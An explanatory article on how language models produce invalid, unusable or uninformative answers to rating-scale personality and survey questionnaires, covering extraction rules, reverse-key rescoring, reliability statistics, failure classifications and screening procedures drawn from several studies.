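# Invalid and Unusable Answers from Language Models to Rating-Scale Questionnaires

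## How a language model answers a rating-scale questionnaire

A rating-scale questionnaire is a list of statements or questions, called items. A respondent answers each item by picking a point on an ordered scale, for example from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Psychologists and survey researchers wrote these questionnaires for people, but now also give them to language models and turn the models' answers into scores for personality, values or attitudes.

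Language models sometimes fail to give a number. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 42 items from the European Social Survey and told it to output a single number. When Wang told the model to answer as a described person, a program could read a rating from 99.99% of the outputs. When Wang instead asked how that person would respond, the program could read a rating from only 77.28% of 863,100 outputs. The rest included computer code, repetitions of the scale, and continuations of the prompt. The unreadable outputs came from items with wide scales, and Wang concluded that this part of the experiment could not show whether the change of wording had affected the answers.

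Some researchers give questionnaires to language models to describe the models themselves. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and treated each model as one respondent. Other researchers want to simulate people, so they give the model a persona, which is a short description of a respondent whose answers it should produce. Wang built personas from 20 demographic variables. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) started from 14,000 real respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries.

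A study's purpose affects what a missing number means. In a simulation of human respondents, it usually means the model gave no rating where a real person did. When the model is the subject, declining to answer is part of the behaviour under study. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified every output before scoring it, because it treated a refusal as evidence about the questionnaire that should not be dropped.

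### From item to prompt

For example, four items might measure neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood. "I worry about things" and "I get stressed out easily" are forward-keyed, which means that agreement indicates more neuroticism. "I keep my cool" and "I am relaxed most of the time" are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less. The wording follows Meyer and colleagues and the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of several thousand items.

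The researcher has to add instructions to each item. People filling in IPIP's sample form are told to describe themselves in relation to others of their own sex and roughly their own age. A model has no sex or age, so the researcher must decide whether to keep that instruction. The prompt also has to present the rating scale clearly. Wang's prompts gave most scales as bare digits, so the model had to infer which end meant what.

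Researchers must also choose how many items to send at once. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, offers three arrangements: each item in a fresh chat, the items one after another in the same chat, or the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. For 16 questions and one persona, the single prompt took 723 input tokens (the units of text that a model processes), against 4,288 for separate chats. But with a single prompt, the model can also return more or fewer numbers than there are items, which makes the output invalid. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) accepted an output only if it had the expected count of integers, all between 1 and 7, and otherwise sent the same prompt again, up to three more times.

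IPIP advises that the order of the items and the number of response options matter little for people, but it is not safe to assume the same for language models. When Kreutner and colleagues tested models from 2024 with the answer options in reverse order, they counted 8% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B as fully robust, and 50% from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Small prompt errors do not always change the main findings, though. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) left out a space in every prompt of their main data collection, and their main findings held when they restored it for a subset.

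### From prompt to text

A model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Meyer and colleagues set it to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. Wang set it to 0.7, where the same prompt can produce just "4" one time and a sentence the next.

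The first token a model generates may not be a digit. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024) ended one of its prompts with "You only need to give the number". Such an instruction makes a digit more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Only seven of twelve models gave valid answers to the paper's personality questionnaire. The text can also stop too early or never start. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-5, which generates hidden reasoning before its visible answer, used a median of 320 reasoning tokens per rating, and nine calls hit the limit of 2,048 tokens and returned nothing.

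Researchers can avoid free text by limiting the output to the permitted answers while the model produces it (restricted generation), or by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly. They can also let the model write at length and classify the text afterwards.

### From text to number

An extraction rule turns the output into a scale value or marks it as unusable. Any sensible rule works on a bare "4", but sentences can cause errors. Suppose the output for "I am relaxed most of the time" is "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 2". A rule that takes the first number records 1. A rule that takes the last number correctly records 2, but would record 5 from "2, where 5 is very accurate".

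Studies differ in which number they take from a model's reply. The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) takes the first number that is a valid option, and it reads numbers whole so that "10" does not become "1". *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) took the leading digits and treated 33 values outside the scale as missing. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that a last-number rule had recorded the wrong figure for 25 of one model's 2,400 ratings. Fourteen of the wrong figures were within the scale, so a range check could not catch them.

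A stricter rule accepts only outputs that contain a number and nothing else. Eriksson and colleagues chose this rule because some of GPT-5's refusals included a number within the scale that answered a different question. When asked to estimate how people in a named society would rate a behaviour, the model declined and offered a general estimate instead. A looser rule would have recorded that estimate as an answer about the society. The stricter rule also rejects clear answers such as "I'd say 4", which are lost unless the researcher asks again.

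The software that extracts ratings from replies can fail even when the model does not. In the same project, a parsing fault left the ratings column filled for only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 calls. The researchers could repair the error only because they had saved all the raw replies. Once they parsed those replies, the average correlation between the model's estimates and the survey rose from .209 to .27. Checking a parsing rule by hand also helps. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a rule-based parser agreed with human annotation on 97.6% of 127 outputs that were not a single number.

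### From numbers to a score

Before anyone can combine the four answers, the reverse-keyed ones have to point the same way as the others. The rule is to add the lowest and highest values of the scale and subtract the answer. On a 1 to 5 scale that is 6 minus the answer, so 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays put, which matches IPIP's official scoring. Here is an invented run, a run being one complete administration of a questionnaire to one model:

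| Item | Keying | Output | Number read | After rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | "4" | 4 | 4 |
| I get stressed out easily | forward | "I'd give this a 4." | 4 | 4 |
| I keep my cool | reverse | "2" | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I am relaxed most of the time | reverse | "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 2." | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The average is 4.0, a fairly high neuroticism score. With the first-number rule, the last row becomes 1, then 5 after rescoring, and the average rises to 4.25. Without any rescoring, the answers 4, 4, 2 and 2 average 3.0, a middling score that looks as plausible as the other two.

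The formula for rescoring reverse-keyed items is sometimes wrong. Ai and colleagues print it as 7 minus the answer for a scale from 1 to 7, but it should be 8 minus the answer. The printed formula turns a 7 into 0, which is not on the scale, and a neutral 4 into 3. It makes every reverse-keyed item one point too low, so the error in a trait's average depends on the share of its items that are reverse-keyed. Ten of their 20 extraversion items are reverse-keyed, which would lower the average by 0.5, as are five of the 14 neuroticism items, which would lower it by about 0.36. Confusing the direction of the key can also cause scoring errors. IPIP's 50-item form scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so "Worry about things" has a minus sign there and a plus sign in the example above.

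The last step in IPIP's instructions is to sum the rescored values, so a missing answer lowers the score. If the fourth output had been a refusal, the sum would have dropped from 16 to 12, as though the model had answered zero. Averaging the three remaining items would keep the score at 4.0, but this assumes that the missing answer would have resembled the others.

### Unusable and uninformative answers

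Most of the failures described so far produce unusable answers, which researchers can count. An unusable answer is an output that does not give a single value within the scale, such as a refusal, a number off the scale, a repetition of the item, or a block of code. Unusable answers lower coverage, which is the share of requested answers that are usable.

An uninformative answer is a value within the scale that does not depend on the item's content. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to all 300 items. They answered every item with a valid rating, but the ratings do not measure personality, because giving the same rating to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" is contradictory.

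You can't tell from a single answer whether the item influenced it, because a "4" looks the same either way. The evidence has to come from the pattern across items, and reverse-keyed items supply most of it. If a model answers 4 to every item in the example, the rescored values are 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average 3.0. Any other constant answer also averages 3.0, because each forward-keyed item contributes the constant and each reverse-keyed item contributes 6 minus the constant. A reader who sees only the final score would conclude that the model is moderately neurotic. If all the items were forward-keyed, the same answers would average 4.0 and be mistaken for a strong trait.

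The two problems can also combine. If the model answers 4 to the first three items and refuses the last, the average becomes 3.33, and the apparent shift towards neuroticism comes only from the missing answer. Published lists of failure types, including the five categories of Ai and colleagues, tend to put unusable and uninformative answers side by side.

### Internal consistency

Psychologists have a standard check on whether items belong together. Internal consistency is the degree to which respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others, after rescoring. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

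α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. One of IPIP's ten-item scales has an average correlation of .36 among human respondents, so alpha is 3.6 divided by 4.24, or .85. Four items with the same average correlation would reach only .69. That is close to the .68 that IPIP lists for a real four-item neuroticism scale with two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. A longer questionnaire gets a higher alpha from the same amount of agreement, which is worth remembering when someone reports a high alpha for 60 items.

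Alpha needs respondents who differ from one another, so studies that describe models usually compute it across a panel of models. It measures how closely the answers to different items vary together, whatever the reason. Suppose each model gives the same number for every item, but the number differs between models. On four forward-keyed items, the answers correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, the best possible value, although no model's answers depended on any item. If two of the four items are reverse-keyed instead, rescoring turns the correlation between opposite-keyed items into −1. Four of the six pairs are opposite-keyed, so the average correlation is −1/3 and the denominator of the formula is zero. Alpha is then undefined because every model has the same score, exactly 3.

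Real panels show the same pattern, but less strongly. Meyer and colleagues found alphas of .85 to .96 on scales with almost all items forward-keyed, and alphas around or below zero on balanced scales. They attribute this to directional response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. A high alpha from a questionnaire keyed mostly in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has the trait.

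### Skipped questions and careless responding

Survey researchers faced both problems long before language models. People skip questions, and data files record the gap with codes such as "don't know" or "no answer". These codes can enter a simulation when a persona is built from a person's survey record. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) removed them from the human records and left the corresponding clause out of the persona description. Models and people also leave some of the same questions unanswered. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* excluded eight questions that at least one of its models did not answer, and four of these were among the questions that human respondents most often left blank.

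The human counterpart of the uninformative answer is careless responding. In *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, Welz and Alfons (2023) adopt a definition under which a response is careless if it is not based on the content of the item. This covers people who do not read the item, do not understand it or cannot be bothered to think about it. Their answers may be inconsistent, hardly vary or come impossibly fast. The definition does not require intention, so it applies fairly well to models.

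Many people begin a long questionnaire attentively and lapse from fatigue or boredom. Welz and Alfons look for the item at which this happens so that they can treat the later answers as missing. A language model does not tire or lose interest. If each item is asked in a new chat, its position in the questionnaire cannot affect the answer. In a shared chat, earlier answers become part of the prompt and may influence later ones, but not through fatigue or boredom. Response speed is not a sign of inattention in a model either. IPIP's reason for mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is that it encourages people to pay attention. That reason does not apply when a model sees one item at a time, but the mixture still helps detect answers that ignore the content.

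Models refuse questions for different reasons than people skip them. A person may leave an item blank because they don't know the answer, find the question intrusive, or missed it. A model can refuse because its developer trained it to decline certain requests, and that training may also make it decline harmless questionnaire items. Refusals are therefore likely to cluster on particular subjects. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* excluded eight questions, most of which concerned controversial topics or specific institutions.

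## Classifying and screening failed answers

Ai and colleagues published an early list of failed answers in 2024, after giving twelve models a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. They sorted what they called "unreasonable responses" into five categories:

1. All the answers are the same number.
2. All the answers are on one side of the midpoint: either every answer is 4 or higher, or every answer is 4 or lower.
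3. The numbers fall outside the range from 1 to 7.
4. The output cannot be scored, for example because the model apologises and asks for more context.
5. The output is something other than a score, such as a statement repeated from the questionnaire.

A researcher can spot an off-scale number, an apology or a repeated statement in a single output, but has to look at the whole run to detect constant or one-sided answering. If a model gives an off-scale answer such as 9 to one item, the rest of the run may still be usable. A run of identical answers, however, contains no usable data.

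The categories also overlap. A run of 7s is both constant and one-sided. The sample output for the fourth category begins like a refusal ("I'm sorry, but as an AI language model") and then states that the prompt is unclear, so it could count as a refusal or as a misunderstanding.

### Other lists of failures

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, ran into different failures because they asked for a different format. They put 249 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to six models and asked for the answers in JSON, a text format that pairs each question's label with a value. They write of seven types of unexpected reply, but their table lists eight:

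- a null value in place of an answer
- answers to questions that were not in the prompt
- extra text around the JSON
- faulty JSON
- an incomplete answer to a yes-or-no list
- two contradictory answers to one question, such as 1 and then 2
- more choices than the question allowed
- a refusal

In several of these cases the model's choice is still readable. Liu and colleagues removed the extra text, corrected the faulty JSON by hand and ignored the surplus answers. A strict program would have rejected many of these outputs, so a failure rate depends partly on how much the researcher is willing to repair. When answers contradicted each other, Liu and colleagues kept the first one, which is harder to defend because it records a contradiction as an ordinary answer. Their list also has no category for problems across a whole run, so a model that answered 2 to every question would pass.

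*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) defines an output as valid if it contains exactly one of the offered options, and invalid if it contains none or several. Annotators applied this definition to 1,068 outputs from eight models answering the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, which has eleven items with five-point scales. About 10% of the outputs were invalid, and most of those came from two small models, Zephyr-7b (38% invalid) and Qwen 2.5-0.5B (30%). The invalid share was no more than 3% for any of the other six models, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

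Some invalid outputs result from the rating scale or the coding rule. Points 2 and 4 on the scale have no verbal label, so the annotators could not place the answer "often", which might mean 4 or might be short for "very often", the label of point 5. They also rejected paraphrases. One item asks whether the respondent is typically unable to get what they want out of life, and one model replied in character that she was "rarely, if ever, unable" to achieve her goals. Most readers would match that to "never or seldom", but the guidelines required a recognisable option.

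*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* sorted the outputs of eight models, most of them released in 2026, into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed outputs and errors. It recorded separately whether an output had hit the length limit, because a truncated output can still contain a readable answer. These labels apply to single outputs, so they can miss a problem that is visible only when the answers are examined together. On one of the study's five sets of prompts, which asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a readable answer of exactly zero to every item that could be scored.

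### A combined classification

The table below merges these lists. The examples assume a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

| Category | Example | Level | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | an empty reply, a null value, a failed request | answer | empty text or an error code |
| Echo | "I keep my cool." | answer | comparison with the prompt |
| Refusal, deflection or hedge | "As an AI, I have no personality to rate." | answer | search for typical phrases, then reading by hand |
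| Malformed output | a block of computer code | answer | no permitted answer in the text |
| Ambiguous answer | "3 or 4"; "2, very accurate" | answer | more than one scale point fits |
| Off-scale value | "9"; "4.5" | answer | comparison with the permitted values |
| Answer to another item | a rating for item 5 when the prompt contained only item 6 | answer | comparison of item labels |
| Constant answering | 4 for all 80 items | run | share of the most common rating |
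| One-sided answering | only 4s, 5s and 6s on a questionnaire with mixed keying | run | lowest and highest rating |
| Inconsistent answering | 7 for both "I keep my cool" and "I get stressed out easily" | run | comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items after rescoring |

Failed requests should be classified separately because they may have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, 84 calls to GPT-5 returned no content, and 74 of those were failed requests. The benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* puts empty outputs, unreadable JSON and outputs without a valid option under a single label, "invalid/refused", so its results don't show how often a model declined to answer.

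Off-scale values include numbers between two scale points and numbers beyond the ends of the scale. When Wang told Llama to answer as a described person, the program rejected only 64 outputs, and almost all were halfway between two permitted ratings. A check that only tests whether a number lies between 1 and 7 would accept 4.5.

### The order of the checks

The checks can give different results in a different order, so a researcher should fix the order before looking at any scores. Five checks apply to each output:

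1. Did the call return any text?
2. Is anything left after removing text copied from the prompt, such as the item or the phrase "on a scale of 1 to 7"?
3. Does the output decline to answer?
4. Does it give exactly one answer to the item in question?
5. Is that answer one of the permitted values?

Copied text has to be handled first because it can cause errors in the later checks. For example, a phrase search might count an echoed item that contains "I can't" as a refusal. The refusal check comes before the search for a number because, as Eriksson and colleagues found, some refusals contain a number within the scale.

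Text searches for refusals need to be checked by hand. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", but its original search missed several refusals because the models had used curly apostrophes and the search terms had straight ones. The study also counted texts under 50 characters as refusals, but only among the models' written explanations, because a correct rating is a single character long.

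Here is how the five checks treat eight invented outputs for the item "I am relaxed most of the time":

| Output | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, because the request failed | 1 | no output |
| "I am relaxed most of the time." | 2 | echo |
| "As an AI I don't have moods, but most people would say 5." | 3 | refusal |
| "On a scale of 1 to 7, I would say 5." | passes all five | usable: 5 |
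| "2, very accurate" | 4 | ambiguous: the number and the label disagree |
| "3 or 4" | 4 | ambiguous |
| "9" | 5 | off-scale value |
| "4" | passes all five | usable: 4 |

A program that recorded the first number in each output that was on the scale would produce ratings for five of the eight outputs: 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the final 4 would be certain to be right. But more careful pattern-matching can do well. Stroligo and colleagues tested a program that compares the words of an output with the words of each option and marks ties as invalid. It agreed with the annotators on 96% of the outputs from the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, and none of the trained classifiers beat it. Its accuracy fell to 81% for Zephyr-7b, which produced long answers and many invalid ones.

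Once the single answers are clean, four checks apply to the run:

6. Does every item have one answer?
7. Are the answers all, or nearly all, the same?
8. Are they all on one side of the midpoint?
9. Do forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items agree after rescoring?

*CWF* (2026) used nearly the same order for human ratings of popular science articles. The researchers first required all 40 ratings to be present and within the scale and removed duplicate respondents. They then excluded anyone who had given the same rating throughout, and finally checked for conflicts between positive and reversed items. They did this before they knew which writing system each rating belonged to, so they could not choose exclusions that favoured their own system. They kept 92.3% of the questionnaires.

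The check for constant answers has to use the raw ratings, because reverse-scoring some items turns a run of 7s into a mixture of 7s and 1s. *More than just noise*, a study of careless human respondents, therefore computed its "longstring" index, the longest unbroken series of identical answers, before reversing any items. For a model that sees each item in a fresh chat, item order does not matter, so the share of the most common rating is a better measure. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) used a similar share for models that had to keep or withdraw their answers to questions. It took the idea from a clinical personality test's scale for detecting fixed responding.

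It is less clear how large a share should count as a failure. In *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) know of no well-founded rule for setting such thresholds in human surveys, where small changes to the threshold can greatly alter how many respondents a study excludes. They add that three identical answers to three items are weak evidence of careless responding, since an attentive person may easily give them. Eighty identical answers to items keyed in both directions are much stronger evidence. Reporting the share lets readers apply a different threshold.

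### How Ai and colleagues screened twelve models

Ai and colleagues used a questionnaire of 180 statements from three existing tests. Two of the tests measure the Big Five personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness), and the third is based on the Myers-Briggs personality types. The researchers wrote five prompts based on the instructions of established tests and used each ten times, for up to 50 runs per model. They then removed the responses that fell into their five categories.

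Seven models remained: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM3, Mistral-7b, Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-33b and Zephyr-7b. Baize, InternLM, MPT, Qwen-14b and Tulu-2 gave no valid responses. The paper does not report how many responses fell into each category, so it is unclear whether these five models refused, repeated the statements or answered 4 to everything.

For each remaining model, the researchers averaged the valid answers to each statement and rounded the result to a whole number. They then ran two reliability checks on 80 of the statements, all from a single Big Five test. They compared the results with those of 16 Chinese students with advanced English, who each answered the questionnaire once.

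The first check, called Consistency, asks whether the rescored answers for each trait are on the same side of the midpoint. For each trait, the researchers count the statements on the more common side. N_c is the total across the five traits, and N_t is the number of statements, 80. The score is

Consistency = (N_c / N_t − P_min) / (1 − P_min)

P_min is the lowest possible share. For each trait, at least half of the answers must be on one side, rounded up if the number of statements is odd. The five traits have 14, 20, 14, 19 and 13 statements, so the minimum is 7 + 10 + 7 + 10 + 7 = 41, and P_min is 41/80, or 0.5125. The formula rescales the range of 41 to 80 statements to a score from 0 to 1.

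The second check is split-half reliability. The researchers divided the 80 statements into two halves with similar content and calculated the rank correlation between the two halves' scores. A half-length test is less reliable than the full one, so they adjusted the correlation r with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of .82, for example, becomes a reliability of .90.

In the results below, the number of statements on the more common side follows from the published Consistency scores:

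| Respondent | Consistency | Statements on the more common side | Split-half reliability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 80 | .90 | yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.97 | 79 | .88 | yes |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.82 | 73 | .69 | yes |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.79 | 72 | .72 | yes |
| Vicuna-33b | 0.64 | 66 | .61 | yes |
| Mistral-7b | 0.46 | 59 | .66 | no |
| Zephyr-7b | 0.28 | 52 | .64 | no |
| Lowest human score | 0.49 | 60 | .57 | |

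All seven models exceeded the lowest human reliability, so the split-half check excluded none of them. The consistency check excluded Zephyr-7b, which was well below the human range, and Mistral-7b, which missed it by one statement out of 80. The lowest score among 16 people is an unstable threshold, because a seventeenth person could have lowered it by more than one statement. The comparison also favoured the models, because averaging up to 50 runs removes much of the random variation in a model's answers, whereas each person's score came from a single attempt.

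### Testing the screen

The Consistency score would detect a run in which a model answered 7 to all 80 statements. After rescoring, the forward-keyed statements would stay at 7 and the reverse-keyed ones would become 1. The more common side would then have 9 statements for neuroticism, 10 for extraversion, 9 for openness, 10 for agreeableness and 7 for conscientiousness. That is 45 of 80, or 0.5625, which gives a Consistency of about 0.10.

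A model that answers 4 to everything, by contrast, gets a Consistency score of 1.00, the same as GPT-4. Correct rescoring leaves every 4 unchanged, and a 4 counts as on both sides because the rule is "4 or higher" or "4 or lower", so all 80 statements agree. The split-half check may also miss this failure. The paper gives a shortcut formula for rank correlation that is exact only when there are no ties. In a run of 4s all the ranks tie, so the shortcut gives a correlation of 1, while the full formula gives no value. The check for constant answers therefore has to come before the Consistency score.

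That check can also miss nearly constant runs if it flags only those with identical answers. A run with 78 fours, one 3 and one 5 is neither constant nor one-sided by the paper's definitions, and it scores at least 0.97 on Consistency.

Averaging across runs can also let random answers pass screening. A model that picks numbers from 1 to 7 at random would rarely, if ever, produce a constant or one-sided run. Over 50 runs, its average would round to 4 for more than 90% of statements, and the averaged answers would score above 0.9 on Consistency. A split-half correlation between individual statements, calculated with the full formula, would be close to zero and would reveal the randomness, but scoring each run separately before averaging would be simpler.

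The paper's error in reversing the scale, 7 minus the answer where it should be 8 minus the answer, affects the Consistency score through only two ratings. A 3 on a reverse-keyed statement should become 5, which is above the midpoint, but the printed formula makes it 4, which counts on both sides. A 4 should stay 4 but becomes 3, which counts only as below the midpoint. All other ratings stay on the correct side. The effect can still be large:

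| Invented run | Consistency with 8 minus the answer | Consistency with 7 minus the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to everything | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 to everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 to everything | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 to forward-keyed and 4 to reverse-keyed statements | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the printed formula, a run of 3s gets a perfect score, while a run that leans slightly towards every trait looks almost as inconsistent as possible. If the researchers used this formula in their analysis, it could have changed the result for Mistral-7b, which was one statement short.

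### Is one-sided answering impossible?

Ai and colleagues justify their second category by saying that it is "impossible" for a participant to give only answers of 4 or higher, or only answers of 4 or lower, because the questionnaire describes each trait both positively and negatively. But one-sided answers can be consistent by their own measure. In the last row of the table above, every answer is a 4 or a 5, and the Consistency score with correct reversal is 1.00. A respondent can lean slightly towards "Finish what I start" and be unsure about "Leave things unfinished" without contradiction.

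A sincere respondent can also agree with both opposing statements, or disagree with both. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person of average height, who truthfully disagrees with both "I am tall" and "I am short" and agrees with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short". Rating-scale items tend to be strongly worded, so someone with a moderate personality may have good reason to reject the statements at both ends. Elek and colleagues warn against treating every such pattern as a mistake, but they have not yet tested how much the pattern matters in real questionnaires.

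The height example shows why disagreeing with every item is easier to defend than agreeing with every item. A person of average height can sincerely disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short", but nobody can sincerely agree with both. Agreeing with two opposite items makes sense only if they are negated, as in "I am not tall", or if the trait varies with the situation. A model's answers are therefore more suspicious if it gives 6 or 7 to both "I keep my cool" and "I get stressed out easily" than if it gives 2 or 3 to both.

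A sincere person is also much more likely to be moderate on one trait than on five. To give a one-sided run, they would have to be moderate or unsure on nearly every trait in the questionnaire, which must be rare. Directional response bias is a more likely explanation for such runs in language models, since Meyer and colleagues found it across a large panel.

The midpoint needs separate treatment because all five prompts defined 4 as "not sure". Four of them used 1 and 7 for disagreement and agreement or for whether the statement applied. A language model that is unsure whether any of the statements applies to it would be following the instructions if it answered 4 every time. Such a run doesn't measure the model's personality, so it should not produce a trait score, but it may be a sincere answer and is closer to a "don't know" than to a run of 7s.

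For these reasons, a constant run should not receive a personality score, but researchers should examine a one-sided run before discarding it. A good first check is to compare the model's average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If it averages 5.8 on the forward-keyed items and 4.1 on the reverse-keyed ones, it is distinguishing between them even though its answers stay on one side of the scale. If both averages are 5.8, the direction of the items made no difference to its average answer.

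## Out-of-range numbers, repeated text and malformed output

Off-scale numbers, repeated prompt text and blocks of code often make sense as continuations of the prompt. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in web pages, books and program code, and then train it to respond to requests. A questionnaire prompt, with its numbered scale and list of personal details, can resemble a printed form more than a request, and a form usually continues with another question.

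Malformed output is also partly due to chance, because at a temperature above zero the software sometimes picks an improbable first token. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so an output that starts like a computer program is likely to continue as one.

### Where the stray text and numbers come from

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of stray answer to an instruction quoted in the prompt. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models and Phi-3 answered the quoted question first on 62 or 63 of 64 items. The Qwen3 models then usually gave the forecast as well, so their typical output was "A" followed by "50". When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction,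 the Qwen3 models no longer started with a letter. A questionnaire prompt that includes an example item or an earlier question carries the same risk.

Small formatting faults can have a similar effect. The prompt template for one Mistral model left out a separator at the end, and the model's most probable first token was a letter on 46.9% of the items. Adding a space reduced this to 1.6%.

Personas give the model more numbers to copy. Wang's personas included age, birth year, years of education and income decile. A copied birth year is easy to spot because it is far off the scale, but a copied income decile of 6 looks like a normal answer on a scale from 0 to 10. In an early version of the study, the personas contained information that overlapped with seven of the survey items. One of these items asked how many people the respondent can discuss personal matters with, and the model's answers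 correlated at .85 with the real ones. The correlation fell to .04 once Wang removed the overlapping information. In this case copying produced correct answers, so a check for valid numbers would not have detected it.

Answers between two scale points may follow the instructions. Wang asked for "ONLY a single number within the scale range", and 2.5 is a single number within the range from 1 to 4. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* used prompts that required a whole number, which rules out 2.5.

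Some outputs hit the length limit before the model reaches an answer, mostly with models that reason at length first. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, gave five reasoning models multiple-choice knowledge questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs reached the limit during reasoning, mainly because the model had started to repeat itself. A higher limit would not help much with those outputs, since a model stuck in a loop can keep repeating itself until it reaches the new limit.

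### Wang's 196,067 failures

Wang examined failed outputs in more detail than other questionnaire studies did. The study used 42 items on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and religion from Round 11 of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang randomly drew 685 respondents from each country, to match the smallest national sample, and turned each one into a persona written in English. Two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, then answered every item for every persona.

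Each model did this with two prompts. The first-person prompt began "Adopt the following persona and respond as if you were this person." The third-person prompt began "Consider a person with the following background:" and asked how this person would respond. Everything else stayed the same, including the scale and the request for a single number. Each combination of model and prompt therefore required 685 × 30 × 42 = 863,100 outputs. The number of outputs that Wang's program could not read was tiny in three of the four combinations:

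| Model | Prompt | Unreadable outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | first person | 619 | 0.07% |
| Qwen | third person | 71 | 0.01% |
| Llama | first person | 64 | 0.01% |
| Llama | third person | 196,067 | 22.72% |

Wang divided Llama's failures in the third-person condition into three groups. Of all 863,100 outputs, 5.75% had an off-scale number of at most 1,000, 8.25% had a number beyond 1,000, and 8.71% had no digit at all. Outputs without a digit made up about 38% of the failures.

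Wang then tested four possible explanations.

Truncation at the length limit does not appear to have caused the failures. The failed outputs had a median length of only 61 characters, and none came within 2% of the limit.

**Overshoot.** Most off-scale numbers (93.5%) were above the top of the scale, by a median of 39 points, or 6.7 times the width of the scale. That is too far for an exaggerated rating, such as 12 on a scale that ends at 10.

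**Confusion with another scale.** A model that used another item's scale would produce only a few different off-scale numbers, such as 7 on a scale from 1 to 4. The off-scale numbers took 2,963 different values, so such a mix-up cannot explain most of these outputs, though it may explain some.

Models copied some of the rejected numbers from the persona, but copying explains very few of them. Only 2.33% matched a number in the respondent's own persona, compared with 0.94% by chance when Wang shuffled the data. The test covered only rejected numbers, so it could not measure copying that produced a valid rating.

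After ruling out these explanations as the main cause, Wang read the outputs. They included the code, repeated scales and continued prompts mentioned earlier, as well as meaningless numbers followed by a valid answer. Wang gives no count for each type, so it is unclear which was most common.

The two prompts contained the same personas, items and scales, so none of these alone can have caused the failures. Wang attributes the difference in failures to the framing rather than the model. But Qwen failed less often with the third-person prompt than with the first-person one, so the wording caused mass failure only in combination with Llama. The third-person prompt also changed both the opening line and the form of the question, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The wording also does not explain why the failures occurred mainly on items with wide scales.

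A plausible explanation, which Wang did not test, is that "Consider a person with the following background" reads like the start of an exercise, and Llama sometimes continued the exercise instead of solving it. The result means that piloting a prompt on one model gives little information about how another will handle it.

A failure rate of 23% is also far from typical. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* sent 216,450 single-item requests to 50 models. The researchers obtained no usable number from 9,791 of them (4.5%), and only 33 values were off the scale. The true count of off-scale answers may be somewhat higher, because the study's leading-digits rule can turn 4.5 into a valid 4.

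### Five ways to read a number

An extraction rule has to choose when an output contains several numbers. Wang took the first number in the text and rejected the output if that number was not on the scale. As a check, Wang tried four alternatives:

- the last number
- the number after an answer marker, such as "Answer:"
- the only number on the scale, if there is exactly one
- the first number on the scale, wherever it appears

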